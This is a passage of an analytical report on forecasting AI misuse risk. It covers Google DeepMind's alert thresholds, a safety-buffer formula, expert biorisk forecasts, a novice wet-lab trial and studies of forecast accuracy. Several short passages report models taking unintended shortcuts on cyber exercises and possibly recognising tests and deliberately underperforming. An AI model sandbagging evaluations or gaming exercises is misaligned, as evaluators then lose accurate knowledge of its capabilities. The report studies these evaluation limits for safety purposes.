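Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the document released with that model in February, nevertheless describes tests at a "fixed cadence" as well as after large jumps in capability. It doesn't give the interval, and Version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, then in force, didn't set one either, so outsiders could not work out how large the buffer needed to be.

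Google DeepMind also wrote in 2024 that it intended to forecast when models would reach its thresholds. Version 3.1 gives no such dates.

### When Gemini models reached an alert

By February 2026, Gemini models had reached alerts in two areas:

| Model | Area | Was the capability threshold reached? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber | No | Safeguards and more frequent tests |
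| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Cyber | No | Safeguards and more frequent tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | CBRN | Unclear at first, later no | Extra safeguards and further study |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Cyber | No | Continued safeguards |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Cyber | No | Additional tests and continued safeguards |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) bases its cyber findings mainly on 12 exercises at the level of an experienced professional, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. The company ran each exercise between 10 and 200 times and counted it as solved if the model succeeded at least once. This is a good rule for an early-warning test because a criminal can also keep trying.

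Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the 12 exercises, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It used unintended shortcuts in two of those, but experts thought it could probably have solved both without them, so Google DeepMind counted both as solved. The company then tried 13 harder exercises that simulate whole attacks, and the model completed none. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold but not the capability threshold.

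The CBRN alert gave less warning. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to reach the alert, and the company needed further study to decide whether the model had also reached the capability threshold. Deep Think was the first model to reach this alert, so Google DeepMind had no earlier alert to warn it that a model might soon reach the threshold. It released the model with additional safeguards, including monitoring for serious misuse and tests of whether users could get round the protections. By November 2025 the company had decided that the model was below the threshold.

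Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did not reach the CBRN alert, but Google DeepMind kept its safeguards in place. The company had by then changed the definition. The old threshold concerned significant help that would substantially increase the ability of people with few resources to cause mass casualties. The new one requires help that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind considers this closer to real-world risk, and it may be right, but the change also makes it look as if the danger fell while the models improved. The company could have avoided that impression by publishing Deep Think's result under both definitions.

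Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026, raised doubts about the thresholds. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google, in its summary, could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. Google gave Argon first to vetted cyber defenders and said it was strengthening its cyber and CBRN safeguards before a broad release, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026).

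### Calculating the safety buffer

The framework contains no formula for how far below the capability threshold the alert should be, but one follows from its logic. Suppose a model's ability doubles every d months, the company tests it every T months, and a response takes R months.

In the worst case, a model reaches the alert just after a test. The company finds out T months later and finishes its response R months after that. In the meantime, the model's ability has grown by a factor of 2^((T+R)/d). If the alert is a fraction a of the capability threshold, the response is ready in time only if

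a × 2^((T+R)/d) ≤ 1, which means a ≤ 2^(−(T+R)/d).

If tests run every three months and a response takes two months, the alert can be set at most at 65% of the capability threshold when ability doubles every eight months, and at 42% when it doubles every four. For a threshold of a 40-hour task horizon, those limits are about 26 and 17 hours. Both are well below the threshold, whereas version 3.1 describes alerts as only "marginally earlier" than capability thresholds.

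A company that assumes the slower rate can miss the warning completely. If it sets the alert at 65% but ability doubles every four months, a model would go from the alert to the capability threshold in two and a half months, and could pass both between two quarterly tests. AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for cyber tasks, eight months and 4.7 months, differ by almost as much as the assumed and actual rates in this example.

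The formula depends only on the sum of T and R, so testing every month instead of every three months helps as much as having the whole response ready in advance. Either change would raise the limit from 42% to 59% at the faster rate, giving the company fewer false alarms.

Google DeepMind's 2024 definition of the buffer covered the time between tests but not the time for a response. The company said it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise tests, if a model reached the alert before safeguards were ready. A pause can make up for the missing response time, and version 2.0 still mentioned one as a possible part of a response plan. Version 3.1 requires adequate misuse safeguards before an external release, but only adequate security for the weights for further development. Delaying a release protects the public from customers who would misuse the model,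 but does not prevent harm during internal use.

### Where the calculation fails

The formula assumes steady growth, but each new model may be much more capable than the last. If the alert is set at 65% and the current model is at 60%, a new model twice as capable would be at 120% and reach both levels at once. Testing every new model before release would reveal the jump in time to stop the release, but the company would have had no time to prepare. The rise from six to 11 solved exercises between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggests that large jumps happen.

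The calculation also needs a threshold expressed as a number, so that 42% of it can be worked out. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold of February 2025 came close, because AI would reach it by cutting the cost of a serious attack at least tenfold. If that factor doubled every four months, the alert would go off when AI had cut the cost by a factor of 4.2. The later definition may describe the danger better, but it refers to "sufficient uplift" for additional harm "at severe scale" and gives no figure from which to calculate 42%.

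Test scores are a poor substitute, because solving twice as many exercises doesn't make a model twice as capable. Scores on the 12 hard exercises were also close to the maximum, which scores on AISI's cyber tasks had already reached. Google DeepMind anticipated this and had the 13 harder exercises built, but a score of zero is no more informative than a perfect one, because a model that fails only at the last stage of each attack gets the same zero as one that fails at the first. The results would be more useful for forecasting if the company published how many stages the model completed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reported only that the model's cyber abilities had increased and were still below the threshold.

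Finally, the formula assumes the tests reveal everything a model can do. Better tools may later let the same model do more, for example by helping it plan or giving it more computing power. If such tools could raise its ability by half, the limit of 42% would fall to 28%. Even that margin may be too small, since AISI found that a larger token budget alone made the best models' task horizon about seven times as long. Google DeepMind tries to test models with the tools and computing power users are likely to have, but it can't test with tools that don't exist yet.

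A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. This is especially harmful to an early-warning test, because the models that most need further study could get the most reassuring scores. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines deliberate underperformance as part of its CBRN assessment. thezvi found that Argon was much more aware of being tested than earlier Gemini models, though the evidence on whether this affected its results was mixed.

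### Google's misuse reports

Google also publishes threat-intelligence reports that, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, describe how attackers have already used AI. The early-warning tests are meant to show what a model could help attackers do next.

Threat intelligence influences the cyber tests. For Gemini 3 Pro, the company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the previous 15 years. It divided each attack into seven phases, from research on the target to the final theft or damage, and asked one or two experts to estimate the cost of each phase. It also estimated how much of each phase AI could automate. The exercises then tested the skills such attacks require.

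This is a sensible way to test whether AI makes known kinds of attack easier, which is mostly what attackers have used it for so far. The method is less likely to reveal a new kind of attack, and estimates from one or two people can be very inaccurate.

Reports of misuse can also affect safeguards. Under version 2.0, staff were to consider actual and attempted misuse when reviewing protections, and under version 3.1, the company can change its assessment of a model because of incidents after release. The framework also lets the company accept weaker safeguards if there have been few attempts to misuse models of similar ability. But no such record exists for the first model to reach a new level, so a lack of incidents should not count as reassurance.

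Version 3.1 sets no threshold of observed misuse that would automatically trigger an alert or a new test. Such a rule would be useful. If investigators caught criminals using Gemini for a step the tests had rated as beyond its ability, Google DeepMind would know its tests were underestimating the model, and it should repeat them immediately instead of waiting for the next release.

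## Expert forecasts of biological misuse

Testing what a model knows about viruses doesn't show how much more likely a deadly epidemic has become, and there are hardly any past cases from which to calculate this. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) therefore surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for its 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It asked them to estimate the risk in 2028, roughly three years ahead.

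### The panel and its questions

The experts included professors from leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of the experts had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The generalists were "superforecasters", whom the institute invited because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

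FRI asked each participant for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then described 13 results that language models might achieve in tests in early 2026 and asked participants how each would change their estimate.

FRI combined each group's answers by taking the median, the middle answer when they are ranked. If five experts answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3%, while the average is about 2.3%, almost entirely because of the 10% answer. Extreme answers affect the median less, but it doesn't show how much people disagree. In a later FRI survey on nearly the same question, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

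The median expert put the risk for the year at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Some other capabilities had a similar effect. People who go to workshops on AI and biosecurity may worry about AI more than most biologists do, so it is somewhat reassuring that the superforecasters gave similar answers.

Some of the fivefold rise may come from a belief that AI is advancing quickly, rather than from models being good at virology. Anyone who learns that a model passed such a hard test by early 2026 also learns how fast AI is improving.

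FRI also asked participants to assume that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. Under that assumption, the experts' median forecast was 1.25%. With safeguards, it fell to 0.4%, eliminating about 90% of the increase over the baseline. These safeguards were demanding because they required leading models to remain closed and resist jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's refusals), and major economies to make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders.

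The 0.4% estimate also assumes that models are closed, which is easy to miss because the study's abstract mentions only model safeguards and DNA screening. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* notes that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, but the 0.4% is still not an estimate of the risk under current rules, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, at least in AISI's cyber tests.

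### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

The troubleshooting test in FRI's question is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety and two universities. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that 57 virologists helped write the test's 322 questions, many about problems from their own experiments. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the likely cause, and many questions include an image. The writers chose problems whose answers are hard to find with a search engine.

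Each question has four to ten statements, and the person or model has to identify all the true ones. A random guess on a question with five statements has a one in 32 chance of being right. Someone who judges four of the five correctly but gets the last one wrong scores nothing, which helps explain why even specialists do badly. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any source except language models and colleagues.

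TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that virologists with doctorates, who answered only questions in their own areas, averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. A senior researcher on the later novice trial writes for METR (2026) that o3 outperformed 94% of the experts.

Developers still use the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a version with 279 questions, of which it used only the 107 without images. It adds that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A high score therefore shows skill at the kind of problem virologists meet in ordinary research. That skill is useful to someone making a weapon, but it is not the same as knowing how to make one.

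### Overtaken within months

The median participant in FRI's study expected that no model would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio then measured how well such teams did and found that o3 had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey and more than five and a half years earlier than the median forecast. FRI thinks models had probably also reached a second capability on its list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

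There is some doubt about exactly when models matched teams of top virologists. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times, May 2026) reports scores of 55% to 61% for newer models and describes those scores, rather than o3's, as on a par with such teams. If models only reached that level in early 2026, the panel was still wrong by almost five years.

The participants probably lacked the evidence they needed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 26.9% on the test in June 2024 and 33.6% in October, both above the average virologist's score. These results were not published until April 2025, though the main AI companies had received them months earlier. As with AISI's doubling time, insiders could see a trend that public forecasters had to guess at.

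By the panel's reasoning, the estimate for 2028 should now have been close to 1.5%. But the panel had assumed that a model able to answer virologists' questions would also help people in a laboratory, which nobody had tested on a large scale.

### The trial with 153 novices

In June 2025 the non-profit Active Site began an experiment to test whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble parts of the work of making a virus. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The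 other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). These results give no sign that AI helped, and the difference is far too small to show that it made people worse at the tasks.

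The group with AI did do slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. On growing cells, for example, 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without AI. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI either lowering the success rate somewhat or raising it a lot. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis only after they saw how few people finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

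The low completion rates also limit what the main result can rule out. The team had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the rates it found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. A repeat would need about 300 people in each group to raise that chance to 80%, by a standard approximation.

The models were often wrong, which partly explains the result. Joe Torres, a co-author, told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and also found frequent incorrect advice, according to a summary by Homeland Security Newswire. An expert might have noticed the errors. The novices rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because copying a demonstration is easier than following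 a description.

Another study shows that AI helps novices much more with work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The groups were small, with 10 people on the written questions and 47 on the programming tasks. AISI's study of written virus instructions suggests the same conclusion.

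Even on computer-based tasks, novices didn't get the full benefit of the models. Novices with AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the average expert but well below the 43.8% o3 had scored alone. Models alone often outscored the novices using them. A forecaster who treats the model's score as the user's skill will therefore overestimate what the user can do, though the gap may shrink as people get used to working with AI.

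### What the trial can show about newer models

The trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Developers had released better models by then and have released several more since. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on a virology test did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers in mid-2025, but it can't show whether a model that makes fewer mistakes would do so now.

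Other features of the trial make its result hard to apply to a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials in secret, which made their work easier. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks, while a determined group could take years.

The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have some training. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. There are far fewer such people than novices, but they start much closer to being able to do harm.

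As of late 2026, there appears to be no published randomised laboratory trial using 2026 models. The September review still used the 2025 trial as its evidence on novices in the laboratory. So the best evidence on real uplift is more than a year old, while developers can run the virology test on each new model before release.

### Too slow on the test, too fast on the laboratory

Before the trial's results were known, FRI also asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters were the most accurate, forecasting 8% and 16%. The virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30% and 40%, perhaps because they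 have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner.

Forecasters thus expected models to match virologists on a test years later than the models actually did, and greatly overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. Adjusting every forecast towards faster progress would have corrected the first error but made the second worse.

The two surveys also show how uncertain people are about the link between these measures and an epidemic:

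| Assumption | Median yearly risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| **FRI's 2025 study, experts** | |
| None | 0.3% |
| A model matches the best virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |
| **Survey about the trial, all forecasters** | |
| None | 0.3% |
| In a repeat, 25% succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| In a repeat, 50% succeed | 1.3% |

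In the first study, a high test score raised the estimate slightly more (1.5%) than giving half of all non-experts the ability to make a virus (1.25%). The difference is probably noise in a panel of 46, but the figures should not be so close, because the ability would be far more dangerous than the score. Participants may have treated each scenario as a sign that AI was becoming dangerous, without working out how much each would add to the risk.

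The second survey casts further doubt on the 1.5% estimate. FRI ran it after August 2025, when o3 had already matched the virologists, yet the median forecast was again 0.3%. This survey also defined the event slightly more broadly, including outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The comparison isn't exact, because the survey used a different group of forecasters and companies had added safeguards in the meantime. But if the test result had multiplied the risk by five, the median should have risen at least somewhat.

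After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters now expected 7% of an AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the answers for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range given that the 2025 result was based on four successes and one more would have raised it by 1.3 percentage points.

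We will not be able to tell from events which estimate of the epidemic risk was right. The chance of a year without such an epidemic is 99.7% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%. Such a year is therefore only about 1% more likely under the lower estimate, and it would take roughly 190 of them in a row to favour that estimate ten to one. Forecasters can learn from their errors only on questions such as test scores and trial results, so it is worth continuing to ask those questions.

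### The case for acting on the score

AI Frontiers argues that developers should not wait for proof of harm. A company needs months to decide which questions a model should refuse, train it to refuse them and test the filters, and meanwhile anyone can use the model. TIME reports that OpenAI added protections against biological risks to the models it released in April 2025, and that xAI promised safeguards for virology after seeing the test results.

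The timing supports this argument. OpenAI made its precautionary High classification in July 2025, seven months before the trial's results came out. If it had waited for them, it would have spent those months without the additional safeguards, and the results would not have been much help in assessing its next model anyway. Waiting for a statistically significant result would also be unreliable, because a trial of this size would miss a real doubling of the odds about two-thirds of the time.

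Action can be justified even if the risk is much smaller than the experts thought, because an epidemic could kill so many people. In their scenario, safeguards cut the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, which would save an average of 850 lives a year if an epidemic killed 100,000 people, the minimum in FRI's question. A tenth of that benefit would still be 85 lives a year, and the worst epidemics would kill far more than 100,000 people.

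But AI Frontiers overstates the effect of public access to these models when it says that access raises the risk "by orders of magnitude". It argues that a few hundred top virologists have the necessary skills now, and that hundreds of millions of people could get them from AI. The trial provides little evidence that people acquire the skills so easily, and even the experts in FRI's study expected only a fivefold increase, which is less than one order of magnitude.

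### The case for waiting

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that research on AI and biological risk was new, often speculative and weak in its methods. It concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk and that researchers needed better ways to study future ones. Its assessment of the models is now out of date, but the trial has strengthened the case for better methods. Anthropic, which has its own reasons to take the risk seriously, also says that judging AI's contribution requires more than a quiz score and should involve real people.

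Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, explains why a score may matter less than it seems. An attacker has to complete many steps in sequence, most of them physical, while AI helps mainly with research and planning. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, all seven will succeed less than 1% of the time. This is a strong argument that any one novice will fail, but a weaker one that the risk hasn't changed. If AI raised the chance of success at just two of the steps to 90%, the chance of completing all seven would roughly triple, from 0.8% to 2.5%.

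Very few people may also want to carry out a biological attack. David Manheim, who heads a research group on long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "most people don't want to do terrorism". If so, strict limits on models would mostly affect honest researchers who need help with their experiments.

These arguments are strongest against measures with large downsides. A worrying test score is enough to justify tightening a model's filter or screening DNA orders. A company can loosen the filter if later trials are reassuring, and can give verified researchers fuller access in the meantime. Screening is also useful against attackers who don't use AI. A permanent ban on powerful open-weight models would have much larger downsides, so governments should want evidence that real people can do more harm with them before imposing one.

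Waiting is a particular problem with open-weight models, however, because nobody can recall them after release. If a later trial finds large uplift, the model it tested may already be on thousands of computers. A developer could reasonably delay such a release until it has run its own trial, with some trained biologists among the participants. This would hold up the release for months rather than permanently.

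The British government is funding more of this work before anyone has proved that AI helps novices make weapons. According to the Hindustan Times article *Silicon meets DNA*, the government's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up medical research as well as prevent misuse, so a large part of the money would be well spent even if the experts' fears turn out to be exaggerated.

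## How accurate forecasts are at different distances

Anyone can score a forecast after its date has passed if it gave a probability for a clearly defined event. The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

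Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the chance of an event really is 30%, a forecaster who says so can expect an average score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, while one who says 10% to sound more certain can expect a worse score of 0.25. The score also depends on what counts as the event. The NCSC's "unlikely" for automated attacks, read as 30%, would score 0.49 if the Hugging Face attack counts and 0.09 if no attack counts by the end of the period.

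The Brier score is less suitable for rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it 10% scores 0.81 and one who gave it 1% scores 0.98, although the second thought it ten times less likely. The logarithmic score, −ln(p) for an event that happens, separates them more clearly, at 2.3 and 4.6.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Good evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* says that most arguments on the subject rely on a few striking successes or failures, and that a proper experiment would take at least ten years to produce results.

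The psychologist Philip Tetlock started one such experiment in 1988, as a small part of a project on forecasts of one to five years. In the main project, experts struggled to forecast more accurately than people from other fields. They also struggled to beat simple extrapolation on changes of leader, policy and the economy. Their accuracy fell the further ahead they forecast, at a rate that depended on the subject.

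The long-range part had to wait until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The table gives average Brier scores, with those of a forecaster who always predicts no change for comparison:

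| Subject | Years ahead | Always "no change" | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The scores get worse with distance partly because more changes happen in 25 years than in five. A fairer comparison is with a forecaster who knows how often borders will change but not which ones. That forecaster would score 0.09 at five years and 0.17 at 25. The border experts' error was a third lower than this at five years but only about an eighth lower at 25, so they had lost most of their advantage.

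On nuclear weapons, the experts' error at 25 years was still half that of the equivalent forecaster. They gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that occurred and 9% to those that did not. A bomb programme takes years and is hard to hide completely, so in 1997 experts already knew which countries to worry about.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and admit they asked easy questions in a calm period of history.

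AI capabilities change quickly, so the nuclear result gives little reason to expect an accurate forecast of what models will do in 2050. Other factors that affect misuse, such as the age of hospital computers or the number of countries that can make advanced chips, change more slowly, so a ministry has a better chance of forecasting them ten years ahead.

### Forecasts of AI over three years

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about dangers to humanity, including AI, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on those questions.

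Superforecasters and experts both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers their forecasts for three written tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the four outcomes that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to an AI system reaching the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Treated as a yes-or-no question, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

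Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million. So the forecasters did not underestimate technology in general, and it would be wrong to correct every AI forecast by the same amount in the same direction.

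The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individuals in both groups did no better than a program that simply continued existing trends. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual answers, but it did not clearly beat the program either. This result depends on the questions, many of which were about rare events or slow trends. Simple extrapolation can also fail badly, as it did within months for AISI's doubling time.

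### Forecasts of AI over one year

Forecasts can be far off even one year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers, who predicted results for the end of 2025. They were not a cautious group, since half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
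|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking competition tasks solved (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Programming problems solved (SWE-bench Verified) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Advanced mathematics problems solved (FrontierMath) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

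The forecasters predicted mathematics results well and somewhat overestimated programming results. Their largest error on a capability test was on hacking, which matters most for misuse. Some of them had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would attract scrutiny.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecaster gave 60% for cyber, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for biological and other mass-casualty weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy, and they were partly predicting OpenAI's decisions, not just what its models could do.

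The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks a fixed group of experts and superforecasters new questions every month. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected the best 80% task horizon on METR's software tasks to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That was more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert had expected by December.

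Anthropic had announced that model two weeks before the survey opened, so the panel was predicting a jump that had already happened but that METR had not yet published.

The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. But the median expert expected an eight-hour horizon only in 2030. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the start of 2030 implies a doubling time of about 29 months, four times as long. Medians of separate questions need not describe any one expert's view, and an expert may have good reasons to expect a slowdown. Still, a plan based on the 2030 date assumes that slowdown. Even at METR's older doubling time of seven months, the horizon would grow from 3.1 to eight hours by early 2027.

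### Dates that moved in both directions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It described AI taking over programming and then AI research during 2027, and included many figures for specific dates. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, said that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if each is unlikely.

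Those details allowed the group to grade its own predictions in February 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event forecast for two years ahead would arrive about 13 months late. Programming scores were 74.5% in mid-2025, well below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue rate of about $20 billion was slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

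The 65% depends on how the group weighted its predictions. Counting each one equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%, but nearly half of them concern computing power, and the group thought this gave that subject too much weight. The group was grading its own work and could have used equal weighting, but it chose the method that gave a lower score. It also published a spreadsheet so that others can check the grades.

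By then the group had already changed its forecast dates. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported in January 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, now put his own forecast at around 2030, and that the group's new model forecast superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in 2034.

Some prominent estimates made later in 2026 gave much earlier dates. In October, the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner said that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. On 19 November, Defense One's *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought it might arrive as soon as 2027 because AI was speeding up research. These estimates cannot be scored for accuracy, because they describe what could happen without giving a probability. They also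 come from people journalists chose to quote. The median LEAP expert did not expect human-level AI, on a demanding definition, until 2050.

Some bold forecasts have also failed. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a 60% probability that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025. None did, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.36. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, which the same list rates as mostly false.

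### The cases compared

The table sets the eight cases beside the two public forecasts of AI progress. Each row takes one product from the case.

| Product | Forecast horizon | Method | Can it be scored? | Time before events tested or overtook it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC assessment, May 2025 | 20 to 32 months | Judgement in fixed probability terms | Mostly | 14 months (Hugging Face attack) |
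| AISI's cyber doubling time, February 2026 | None stated | Measured trend | Yes, if someone extends it | About 3 months |
| Global Trends, March 2021 | 19 years | Broad judgements and scenarios | Hardly | 20 months (ChatGPT) |
| British AI scenarios, June 2026 | About 4 years | Scenarios | Only some details | 26 days (Hugging Face attack) |
| OpenAI's biology warning, June 2025 | "Upcoming" models | Tests and inside knowledge | Yes, but OpenAI decides the result | 29 days |
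| Anthropic's Risk Report, August 2026 | Mainly the present | Tests and measures of research speed | Partly | About 3 months |
| Google DeepMind's CBRN alert, August 2025 | Until the next assessment | Alert threshold | Partly | None, as the model might already have crossed the capability threshold |
| Biological risk study, 2025 | About 3 years for an epidemic, over 5 for the virology test | Structured expert judgement | The test yes, the epidemic hardly | Months, for the test |
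| LEAP task-horizon forecast, April 2026 | 8 months | Structured expert judgement | Yes | 18 days |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Over 2 years | Scenario with dated figures | Yes | 10 months |

An event that tests a forecast does not always prove it wrong. OpenAI's warning came true, and ChatGPT did not contradict Global Trends, though it exposed that report's lack of dates. The times in the last column look short because they run to the first important event.

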